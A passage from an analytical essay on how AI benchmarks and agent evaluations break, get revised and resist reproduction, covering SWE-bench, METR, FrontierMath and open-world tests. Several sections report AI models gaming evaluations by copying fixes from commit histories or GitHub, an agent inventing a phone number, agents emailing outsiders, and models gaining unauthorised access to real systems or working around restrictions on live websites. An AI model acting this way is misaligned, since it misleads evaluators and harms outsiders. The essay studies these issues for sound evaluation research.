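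In the six months to February 2026, the best score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. It took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six software engineers examine each one. Another team rechecked the problems the engineers reported. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

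The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test so narrow that it accepted only one way of writing the fix. One such task comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. A user had complained that its diagram tool ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The official fix added a function called `get_annotation`. The user's report didn't include that name, but the hidden tests import the function by name, so they crash on any fix that doesn't have it.

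Another 18.8% had tests that were too wide, checking for things the description had not asked for. In a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the official change resolved three separate issues with the function `nthroot_mod`. The description covers only one, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described issue correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

These figures give a rough ceiling for an honest score. Since 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, an agent that can pass everything except the faulty tasks would score:

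$$\frac{500 - 82}{500} = 83.6\%$$

The best score at the time was less than three points below that. The ceiling could be somewhat higher, because OpenAI called the faulty tasks "extremely difficult or impossible" and an agent might guess the right function name. It could also be lower, since 59.4% is a minimum. The 362 unaudited tasks probably don't affect the ceiling much. o3 solved them consistently, so their tests must accept at least some solutions.

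An agent can exceed the honest ceiling if it has memorised the official fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One, from Django, had tests that required a new `edit_only` parameter, which the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the correct detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, and the model implemented it because hidden tests would check the new behaviour. A skilled programmer with only the description would probably have failed.

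Those 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best score. Earlier models may have memorized some of the same answers, so the rise didn't necessarily come from memorization. But nobody could tell from the score any longer whether a new model was better at repairing software or had just been trained on more of Django's release notes.

To check for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. For one fix, Claude Opus 4.5 recalled the file, the method, the four removed lines and the exact wording of a code comment. Because GPT-5 could see the official fix and might have revealed too much, a second AI judge checked the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI published examples but no contamination rate, so the results show that all three models had seen some of the benchmark, but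 not how much this raised their scores.

The audit fits the second premise quite well. The narrow tests had been in the benchmark since 2023, but they had little effect on scores while agents produced few correct fixes for them to reject. By 2026, these tests accounted for a large share of the best models' remaining failures.

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. Its contamination check had found fewer and milder cases in Pro than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete Pro fix from memory. OpenAI retracted the recommendation less than five months later. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the retraction to 8 July 2026 and names Scale AI as Pro's developer.

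OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains the retraction. On the 731 public tasks, the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and OpenAI reviewed them twice. In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). The other review, by five software engineers per task, found 249 (34.1%). The problems included tests that were too strict, tests so lenient that incomplete fixes passed, prompts that left out requirements, and misleading prompts. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified one space where the hidden test required two.

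The flaws in SWE-Bench Pro pushed scores up as well as down, so we can't conclude that its honest ceiling is about 70%, or correct the best agent's score of 80.3% with a single subtraction. If all 200 broken tasks had been impossible, no agent could have scored above 72.6%. The best agent passed about 587 tasks, so even if it passed all 531 sound ones, it must also have passed at least 56 broken ones, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Lenient tests explain some of these passes, and others may have come from lucky guesses, memory or copying.

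The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already replaced SWE-Bench Pro with a test called DeepSWE in its index of coding agents in mid-June, because some models were copying solutions from the projects' commit histories. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76 points as a result and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73. The new ranking may well be more accurate, but anyone who plotted the index over time would see Codex jump 11 points in June solely because the test changed.

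OpenAI did not name a replacement this time. A company that followed its advice therefore has a Verified series that stops in February and a Pro series that stops in July.

### METR's revised time horizons

METR's measurements seem better placed to survive a change of tasks, because their unit is human working time. The group estimates how long a human expert needs for each task and then finds the length at which an agent succeeds half the time, called its time horizon. It does this by fitting a curve to each model's results. For a task that takes an expert time $t$, the predicted chance of success is:

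$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When the task length $t$ equals $h$, the chance of success is one half. In principle, $h$ could stay the same when METR swaps one set of tasks for another, just as a person's height doesn't depend on the tape measure.

In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 (*Time Horizon 1.1*). It added 73, removed 15 and updated 53, generally because a description was confusing, a task was easy to pass by a shortcut, or the scoring contained errors. It also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a widely used framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It then measured some of the same models again, so their results before and after the changes can be compared.

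| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Most of these changes are within the margins of error, but the estimated horizons of older models tended to fall and those of newer models to rise, so progress looks faster on the new suite. GPT-5's horizon was about 16 times that of the later version of GPT-4 on the old tasks and about 59 times on the new ones. For models released since 2023, the horizon's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. The new software explains only a small part of the difference. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and therefore measure a slightly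 different trend.

The new doubling time is within the old one's confidence interval, but METR warns that this is only weak reassurance. The interval shows how much the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the old and new sets share many tasks.

The fourth premise also holds here. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the other 19 were no longer available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the scaffold. Others had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend.

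The new suite did not last long either. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called it nearly saturated. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it put a notice on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Adding longer tasks would fix this but change the suite again. So a benchmark may need replacing even when nothing is wrong with its tasks, because the models have become too good for it.

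### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems. Models can reason at length and run Python code to solve them. Tier 4, the hardest part, began in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems. The best model scored about 5%, and Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, suggested that some problems might stay unsolved for decades. henry (2026) reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

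The 5% and the 97.6% come from different tests. When FrontierMath came out, its makers estimated that 7% of the problems contained errors, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 screened the problems, and mathematicians then checked them. The second version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of problems across all four tiers. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 43.

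Testers also changed the conditions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a tenfold increase in the token budget in November 2025, after models increasingly exceeded the limit. OpenAI reported the 97.6% itself, and its *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the figure to 98%. Epoch has noted that its results can differ from OpenAI's because of the scaffold, the amount of computation or the choice of problems.

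Even so, models clearly improved enormously. At launch, all the models together had solved only three Tier 4 problems across all their attempts. Even if one model of the time could have solved those three and all 12 problems that Epoch later corrected, it would have scored only 15 out of 43, or 35%. The larger token budget might have raised that score a little, but it is very unlikely to have closed the gap to 97.6%.

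Small differences are harder to interpret when the test has changed. The Aggregate Digest (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 58.5% on the 41 private problems of the second version. Evaluators could not tell whether a model that scored 50% on the first version was worse, since faults in up to 19 of the original 50 problems may have lowered its score. The first premise is therefore too strong, because evaluators need identical tests to detect a gain of five points but not a gain of 60.

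Saturation has now made even the second version less useful for comparing the best models. Claude Fable 5 solved 37 of the 41 private problems (90.2%), and Astra solved 40 (97.6%). Epoch has added harder tests, including one built from open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. On that test, henry reports that Astra solved two of 68. These problems require complete proofs that a computer can check, while Tier 4 asked only for a final answer, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

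### Checking tests before release

A serious objection to the second premise is that if strong models can find a benchmark's flaws, developers could use those models to find them before anyone publishes a score. The Pylint tests depended on an unmentioned function name from the start, and many of FrontierMath's errors were equally old, so a careful enough reader could have found these flaws. OpenAI says that flaws are easier to detect now than even a short time ago, because models can inspect prompts, tests and logs in much greater depth.

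Human checking alone has missed many benchmark errors. Three engineers reviewed each task in SWE-bench Verified and missed most of the problems the later audit found, although the later reviewers could see where o3 had failed. FrontierMath's estimated error rate rose from 7% to about a third, which suggests that even expert mathematicians miss many errors when they check their own unpublished problems.

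Early checks with strong models would probably catch many of these mistakes, but not all. In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the agents identified lenient tests as the main issue in 4.1% of the benchmark, while the engineers did so in 9.4%. Today's models may also miss shortcuts that later models will exploit. No check before release can find contamination, because it happens afterwards, when models are trained on publicly available answers. Developers can reduce that risk by keeping tasks private or refreshing them regularly.

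So the second premise holds for some shortcuts and for contamination, but many of the flaws that forced revisions in 2026 were ordinary mistakes. Developers with good tools could have fixed those mistakes before there were earlier scores to compare with.

### Regrading stored attempts

A repair doesn't always require new runs. In January 2026, Epoch AI discovered problems with two Tier 4 questions. One had a faulty grader, so Epoch regraded the existing answers and found that five model settings had been right. The other question was itself wrong, which made the old answers useless, so Epoch reran the corrected version, but only for models that had scored above 10%. A weaker model's score may therefore be off by one problem in 48, or about two percentage points, which seems a reasonable tradeoff for avoiding dozens of runs.

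METR made an even easier repair in March 2026, when it removed an extra penalty that its curve-fitting software had applied by mistake (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). The January figures for Time Horizon 1.1 predate the correction, so they may differ slightly from those on METR's current page. The error did not affect the tasks or the agents' attempts. METR fits each model's curve separately, using that model's recorded results, so it can redo the calculation even for a model that no longer exists.

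What matters is which part of the test changes:

| Repair | What older scores need |
|---|---|
| Remove a bad task | Recalculation from task-by-task results |
| Correct the statistics | Recalculation from task-by-task results |
| Correct the grader or answer key | Regrading of the stored answers or code |
| Change the question or instructions | New runs |
| Close a shortcut in the environment | New runs, unless the logs show that nobody used it |
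| Add harder tasks | New runs |

Many of the faults in SWE-bench Verified are of the kinds that take less work to repair. An evaluator could rewrite the Pylint tests so that they don't depend on a function name, then run them on every old fix that someone has saved. Deleting the 82 faulty tasks and recalculating all the scores on the other 418 would take even less work.

The second method, deleting the 82 tasks, would leave overly lenient tests and contaminated tasks in place. OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 had trouble with, so it was much more likely to find tests that were too strict than tests that were too lenient. In METR's study, project maintainers rejected about half of the code that had passed, which suggests that leniency is at least as important a problem. Removing only the tasks a particular model fails also tends to favour that model.

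Stored logs could also fill the empty cell in the invented example. If they showed that the older model never opened the folder with the answers, its 40% would also be a fair estimate of its score on version 2, apart from chance variation. If it did open the folder, the logs couldn't show whether it would have solved the task without the answers.

Regrading is therefore a strong reply to the third premise when the mistake is in the grading. It helps less with agents than with mathematics answers, because changing an agent's environment can change everything the agent does after the first step. It is also possible only if someone kept the attempts.

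### Keeping old models available

The fourth premise would fail if every old model stayed available and cheap to run. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the trained model for download. Evaluators depend on the developer for access to other models, and the developer may withdraw them at any time.

An evaluator who plans a new version of a benchmark could preserve some comparisons by running the new tasks on every model that is about to be withdrawn. METR ran its new tasks on the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and on o1-preview before OpenAI withdrew both models. It had to use its old testing software, but the results are a much better point of comparison than a guess.

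Having a saved copy of an old model isn't always enough to retest it fairly. GPT-3 came out before models could use tools in the modern way, and an evaluator who built a new scaffold for it would be measuring the scaffold as well as the model. Unreliable hosting can also limit a test. Epoch AI ran the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 through an outside company, Fireworks, to keep the benchmark's problems confidential. The model did as well there as on DeepSeek's own service, but requests failed so often that Epoch tested it on only a random sample of 100 problems from the easier tiers.

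The remaining obstacle is effort. METR makes six attempts at each task, or about 1,000 runs per model. These should take about a day, but restarts, fixes and manual checks for shortcuts usually stretch the work to at least one or two weeks. METR has not kept up even with new releases; its page lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the models it has not measured. Epoch made a similar compromise with the second version of FrontierMath. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* quotes Epoch's announcement that it had added scores for "a selection of notable models".

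Rerunning a selection of old models is often enough. To see how fast the best models are improving, METR needs only the leading model from each period, not all 33. According to the same announcement, the corrections raised FrontierMath scores but left the rankings broadly similar, so Epoch would probably have learned little from rerunning every weak model. Keeping old models available would solve most of the practical problem for recent years, but it can't recover models that are already gone.

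### Linking old and new versions

Exam boards face a version of this problem every year. They can't reuse last year's exam, because students have seen it, but they want this year's grades to mean the same thing. One solution is to include some of the same questions in both exams. If this year's students do better on the shared questions, they are probably stronger. If they do the same on those and worse on the rest, the new exam is probably harder.

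A repaired benchmark often keeps some of its original tasks. Of METR's original 170 tasks, 102 are unchanged in the new suite, and 31 of the original 50 problems in Tier 4 were kept without corrections. Anyone with the old task-by-task results could compare old and new models on these tasks alone. This comparison assumes that each task stays equally difficult for every model. Contamination breaks that assumption, because memorised tasks are easier for newer models, and the resulting higher scores look like improved ability.

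Evaluators can also link two versions of a benchmark through models tested on both. In METR's January results, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 173 minutes on the old suite and no estimate yet on the new one. The two models nearest to it were GPT-5, whose horizon rose by 55% on the new suite, and Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon rose by 11%. Applying those changes to 173 minutes gives a range of about 192 to 268 minutes. This range places the model roughly, but it can't be used to rank the model against GPT-5, whose horizon of 214 minutes on the new suite falls within it. METR added a measurement of the model to its page a few days later, which was a much better solution.

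Linking old and new scores is weakest for the oldest models, because there are no nearby models to compare. To extend the trend back to 2019, METR combined the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new ones for later models. This "stitched" trend has a doubling time of about 196 days, the same as the original. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the stitched trend assumes that the three oldest models would have the same horizons on the new suite, and the horizons of both GPT-4 versions fell by a third or more. If the oldest models' horizons had fallen as much, the doubling time would be somewhat shorter.

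Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* takes a more ambitious approach, combining many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time. The scale can include a model that was never tested on the newer benchmarks, because other models have been tested on both those and the ones it was tested on. When one benchmark saturates or its developers withdraw it, the scale can continue with the others.

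The drawback of the index is that it reduces very different abilities to one number. In the fall of 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. But Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, shows that Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. The overall leader therefore depends partly on the mix of benchmarks, which changes as old tests drop out and new ones come in.

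Linking works best when a revision affects all models in much the same way, as a generally harder set of tasks might. It works worst for the flaws described in the second premise, which help or hurt strong models more than weak ones. A common scale also can't correct a flaw that its component tests share. If the newest models have memorised the fixes in several coding benchmarks, their scores on the scale will rise even if they haven't become better at writing software.

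## How far agent evaluations can be reproduced

Linking two versions of a benchmark works only if each version gives repeatable scores. If a model scores 50% one week and 56% the next on the same test, a six-point difference between two versions may mean nothing. Whether fixed benchmarks are repeatable and open-world evaluations are not, as people tend to assume, depends on what they mean by reproducing a result.

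### Four things called reproducibility

Reproducing an evaluation can mean four different things, and a test may allow only some of them. With SWE-bench, for example, a researcher can download the tasks, the scaffold and the grader and check that they still run. She can also compare her own score with the published one, allowing for chance. If the original team released its logs, she can recheck the analysis without rerunning the evaluation. Later, she can give the same tasks to a new model and compare it with the old one.

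| | Fixed benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the same code | Usually possible while the files, packages and model are available | Possible for the agent, but not for the people and services it dealt with |
| Getting the same result, within chance | Often, for an average score, if the scaffold, budget and machines match | Usually unknown, because there was only one run |
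| Rechecking the analysis | Possible if the team released its logs | Possible if the team released its logs |
| Repeating the task at a later date | Possible, but packages, services and scaffolds may have changed | Possible in name, but in a different environment |

Open-world evaluations match fixed benchmarks only in how well others can recheck the original results from published records. For example, the ten days in which an agent got its app into the App Store can't be recreated, but readers can confirm from the published logs that it invented a phone number. Sandboxed open-world evaluations are more reproducible than the table suggests, since an agent playing *Pokémon Red* gets the same game every time. Except for rechecking, fixed benchmarks are less reproducible than most people expect.

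### Early failures to reproduce agent scores

*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) uses a common definition of reproducibility, that a paper's code and data should be enough to reproduce its results. It reports the results of running published agents five times each. Many published scores were higher than the best of the five runs, and the published scores of some baselines (the simpler agents used for comparison) were lower than the worst. Both errors make a new agent look like a bigger improvement than it is.

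Some reproducibility problems had mundane causes. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, includes three without example tests. Some agents use these tests to check their work, though a model that writes its answer in one go doesn't need them. Two teams dropped the three problems and another wrote tests for them, but leaderboard websites listed results together despite such differences. One of the teams that dropped the problems also marked some failed tasks as correct when it evaluated its agent. The developers of an agent for WebArena made the same error and also left out eight tasks.

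Two evaluators could also get different scores for the same agent on the same tasks if they run the tasks in a different order. For example, WebArena includes a copy of the discussion site Reddit that limits how often a user can post. If an evaluator runs all the posting tasks in a row, the agent hits the limit and is much more likely to fail.

With a limit of $4 per task, a single pass over the full SWE-bench could cost more than $8,000. Few teams therefore ran their agents often enough to report error bars, which made these problems harder to notice.

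### A standard set-up

Kapoor and colleagues built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard partly to fix these problems. Before then, only two of its nine benchmarks had been used to test four or more of its models with the same scaffold.

Their software separates the agent from the benchmark. The agent's developer supplies one function that takes in tasks and returns answers, and the benchmark supplies the task data and scoring. The software launches up to hundreds of virtual machines, one for each task, records every model call and its cost, and shuts the machines down. Setting up a benchmark now takes hours instead of about a week of someone's work, and running one takes hours instead of weeks.

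The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each on average. But the average cost of testing one agent ranged from $13 on the cheapest benchmark to about $450 on Online Mind2Web, which tests web browsing. The team didn't test Claude Opus 4.1 on that benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000. They could afford to test most combinations of agent and benchmark only once, so they couldn't estimate how much those scores would vary by chance.

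The standard set-up makes it much easier to rerun the same code, but it can't control the companies that host the models. On the day DeepSeek released a new version of its R1 model, the hosting company Together AI began serving it under the old version's address. Anyone who ran the same code before and after that day tested two different models without being told. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to other hosts, could by default send successive requests to copies of a model that were compressed to different degrees. When OpenAI removed an interface option for o3 and o4-mini that many scaffolds relied on, those scaffolds stopped working until someone rewrote them.

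Evaluators can freeze the software on their own machines, but old libraries often can't run new models, and even minor updates can subtly change how an agent behaves. Kapoor and colleagues had to choose between updating the libraries and patching the old ones by hand.

### Changing the scaffold

Scores depend on the scaffold, sometimes heavily. On the leaderboard, a scaffold written for CORE-Bench beat a general-purpose scaffold in 9 of 12 comparisons, and one written for software repair beat the same general-purpose scaffold in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. On Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use scaffold and OpenAI's models with SeeAct. An evaluator who used only one of these two would have unintentionally favoured one company's models.

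*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how similarly the same models rank under different scaffolds. Agreement was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.151 on Online Mind2Web. The Online Mind2Web figure is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.577, but that entire interval is below the one for CORE-Bench Hard.

A single comparison can also show a large gap between scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool.

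It is hard to tell how much of such a gap comes from the scaffold, because scores also vary between runs of the same agent. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that single runs of an unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified can differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points. In a small test in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o completed 10 of 15 τ-bench tasks with one scaffold and 6 with another. But it tried each task only once per scaffold, so a rerun with the same scaffolds might also have changed several results.

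Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three widely used scaffolds (Claude Code, OpenCode and the very simple mini-SWE-agent), then repeated many of the combinations unchanged as a control. Switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome on 13% of the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. No scaffold was consistently the best.

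There were exceptions. With one of the Qwen models, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds on a larger set of tasks, apparently because it didn't continue responses that had hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks. So a result about scaffolds from one model may not hold for another.

I think these findings fit together better than they first appear to.

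Liu and Han compared three mature products on coding tasks, while the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold was used for several kinds of work. A scaffold that fits a benchmark badly can greatly lower the score. Liu and Han cite one that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. The difference between two scaffolds that work properly is often no larger than the difference between two runs.

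### Scaffolds that keep growing

Scaffolds also change while keeping the same name. Liu and Han cite a finding that popular ones have more than two releases a day. Someone who repeats an evaluation next year with "Claude Code" will use different software unless they saved the old version.

Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHarnessBench*, tested what happens when a scaffold grows while the model and tasks stay the same. They took 802 existing tasks and released the tools in stages, starting with the most commonly needed. They added each task once the agent had all the tools needed to solve it, and at every later stage a fresh agent tried it again with more tools to choose from. They did the same with written procedures, called skills, and with specialist agents that a lead agent could delegate work to.

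In relative terms, performance on the earlier tasks fell by 12.1% with more tools, 13.8% with more skills, and 46.4% with more specialist agents. The agent still had everything it needed, but it had more options to search through.

But more tools can also help. On 454 office tasks, agents with the full set of tools passed 30.2%, while agents with only the tools each task was known to require passed 26.0%. The agents with the full set used nearly three times as many tokens. The 12.1% decline comes from a different comparison, between the full set and the smaller sets of earlier stages. Because more tools can raise or lower scores, an evaluator can't correct for a larger scaffold by adding a few points to the new score.

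Real updates may affect scores less than the changes in this experiment did. Liu and Han cite another study in which 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold produced no significant change in score with the model held fixed, although token use nearly doubled. An evaluator with a fixed token budget might still see the score drop, because the newer version would run out of tokens sooner.

### Time, memory and outdated packages

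The computer that runs the test can affect the score too. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource limits, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks each time. With the strictest limits, 5.8% of attempts failed because of infrastructure errors, often because a brief spike in memory use shut down the agent's machine. With no limits, the share fell to 0.5%, and the success rate was six percentage points higher.

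Giving agents up to about three times the recommended resources mostly prevented crashes and made little difference to the score. Beyond that, the extra resources let agents solve tasks in ways that had not been possible before. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large collection of Python packages, which exhausts the memory under tight limits before they have written any code. Other models write the mathematics themselves and need far less memory, so which model looks better depends partly on how much memory the evaluator allows. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added only 1.54 points.

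Time limits can matter even more. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a 20-point gap between scaffolds running GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench, which closed when they gave the agents more time. For GPT-5.4 mini, a 30-point gap shrank to 5 points. The slower scaffold had scored lower mostly because it needed longer to finish the tasks.

Speed also depends on how busy the model's provider is. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably for this reason, though it hasn't measured the effect. It recommends being sceptical of leads under three points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to choose new limits for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts than version 3.0. But version 4.0 also drops saturated tasks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the old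 ones.

The tasks in a fixed benchmark can change without anyone editing them, because many download packages or use websites while they run. When Buchanan and colleagues audited the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, they found 28 that needed repair. In about 12 of these (43%), a package, an online service or some web content had changed since release. An agent that failed one of these tasks might have passed it when the benchmark came out.

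AI auditors often disagreed about which tasks had this problem, so the team relied on a simpler check of whether each task's known correct solution still passed. If it didn't, something other than the agent had changed. To repair a task, the team removed the outside dependency where possible and otherwise pinned it to a particular version.

After all the repairs, including those to unclear instructions and tight limits, some scores rose by more than ten points and some agents moved by up to three places. The ranking of the 19 agents changed little overall, with a correlation of 0.958 between the old and new versions. A rough ranking is therefore much easier to reproduce than an exact score.

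SWE-bench has the same weakness. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from a model developer, notes that the official version of SWE-bench Verified produces failures when run because its dependencies have changed. Liu and Han had to drop eight of the 500 tasks because grading them requires a public web service. Epoch AI's version leaves out 16. There may be good reasons to exclude tasks, but even careful evaluators can end up using different tests as a result.

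### What a live environment takes away

Evaluators can fix most of these problems by saving old packages, recording the scaffold's version and matching the time limits, but they cannot save every part of a live environment.

Someone repeating the App Store experiment in 2027 could use the same instructions and a saved copy of OpenClaw, but they couldn't recreate Apple's old forms and rules or get the same reviewers, who approved the app without objections. Other reviewers might have rejected it because its sound switch does nothing, so two agents could do the same work on the same day and get different results.

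On shopping and travel sites, the right answer can change from one day to the next, for example when the task is to find the cheapest room in London for certain dates. The agent can also change the environment, such as by booking the last room.

The information available to an agent also grows. In their paper on open-world evaluations, Kapoor and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell whether an agent with internet access is good at a kind of task or has looked up that particular one. When Liu and Han first ran their coding tasks with web access, the agent downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off internet access.

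Those fixes had been public for years. An account of a single experiment would probably be harder to find, but it could be more useful than an ordinary answer key. The published account of the App Store experiment describes how the agent cut its running costs by handing status checks to subagents. A later agent that read this could do the same from the first hour and seem more resourceful than the original. Publishing the logs therefore makes a fair second run less likely, even though it lets other people recheck the first.

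For all these reasons, an open-world task repeated a year later is not the same test. Suppose an agent publishes a similar app in 2027 for $100. The agent may be better, it may have read about the first attempt, or Apple may have reviewed the app faster. Nearly all of the original $1,000 was spent while waiting for Apple, so a faster review would have greatly reduced the cost even with the same agent.

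The repeated test can still be valid. If Apple wants to know whether agents can flood the App Store with spam in 2027, it needs to test them on the 2027 App Store, and results from 2026 are of limited use. An open-world setting can help a test stay relevant, but it doesn't make the results from the two years comparable. To find out whether the newer agent is better, an evaluator would have to run both agents at about the same time, which is possible only if the older model is still available.

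### Copies of websites

Another option is to build a copy of the environment that never changes. In *REAL*, Garg, Caples and colleagues copied 11 popular websites, including Airbnb, Amazon and Gmail, and wrote 112 tasks for them. They fixed all the prices, available dates and messages, and locked the sites' clocks. In one task, the agent has to book another stay at the last place the user stayed in London and message the landlord. A program checks whether the agent made the right changes by comparing the site's saved data from before and after the run.

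Copies also let evaluators test conditions they can't arrange on a live site. They can make the copy of Uber fail to find a driver, or slow down its responses, and then give every agent the same problem. Nobody loses money if an agent makes a wrong booking.

The agent can still behave differently from one run to the next. An AI model judges the tasks that require a written answer, and its verdicts may vary too. The sites also run on the team's own servers, so other people can use them only as long as someone keeps them online.

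The copies leave out some of the difficulties of using the web. The agent is already logged in and never sees a CAPTCHA. No landlord reads its message, so it never faces a refusal or an unexpected question. The copies are meant to stay the same, but this is also a weakness. By 2030, real travel sites may look quite different, and an agent could do well on the 2025 copies without being able to use the real sites.

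*AI Agents That Matter* gives an example of the problem from WebArena, which also uses copied sites. An agent called STeP led the leaderboard with 35.8%, more than ten points ahead of the next best. Its developers had written fixed procedures for particular kinds of task. For example, to reach a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, the agent added `/user/` and the person's name to the web address. This works as long as the copy exists, but it would fail on the real site if the site changed its addresses.

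STeP's approach made sense because its developers were trying to solve a known set of tasks, but its score could easily mislead someone choosing an agent for everyday use. *AI Agents That Matter* recommends testing agents on websites that have changed, and keeping the changes secret so that developers can't prepare for them. Configurable faults like those in REAL cover some of these changes, but only the ones their designers thought of.

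### Effects on people outside the test

Evaluators can run an agent repeatedly on a copied website without affecting anyone, but each run on a live site may use up a stranger's time or money, which limits how often a responsible evaluator can repeat it. The CRUX team stopped its dry runs before submission for this reason.

Agents can also bother people the evaluators didn't mean to involve. In the AI Village, a project in which several agents pursue open-ended goals together, agents have sent unsolicited emails to people outside the project. Estimating how often an agent does this would take many runs, and the agent could send more unwanted emails in each one.

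Some evaluations cause more serious harm. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests before release. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Nobody should repeat those tests under the original conditions, even if a second result would be useful.

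In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. While the suspension lasts, Anthropic can't rerun its earlier live tests unchanged. It can run them offline, but that changes the test because the agent can't read current documentation or deal with a real website.

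Adding safeguards can change the results of tests that are still being run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when an agent tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. An agent tested before the classifier was added might have taken the same action, carried on and passed, so a later agent's lower score may partly reflect the classifier. It is reasonable to accept this to protect outsiders, but evaluators should record when they add such a safeguard and how many runs it ends.

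## What one long run can establish

Repeating an open-world evaluation is expensive and may bother outsiders, so most published ones consist of a single run. One success is good evidence that an agent can do the task, but weak evidence of how often it would succeed and hardly any evidence that it would do better than another agent.

Let $p$ be the agent's chance of success on any one attempt. If $p$ were below 5%, a success on the first attempt would be a stroke of luck that happens less than once in 20 times. Statisticians conventionally rule out values of $p$ that make the result this unlikely. After one success in one attempt, they can therefore say with 95% confidence only that $p$ is at least 5%. After $n$ successes in $n$ attempts, the lower bound is:

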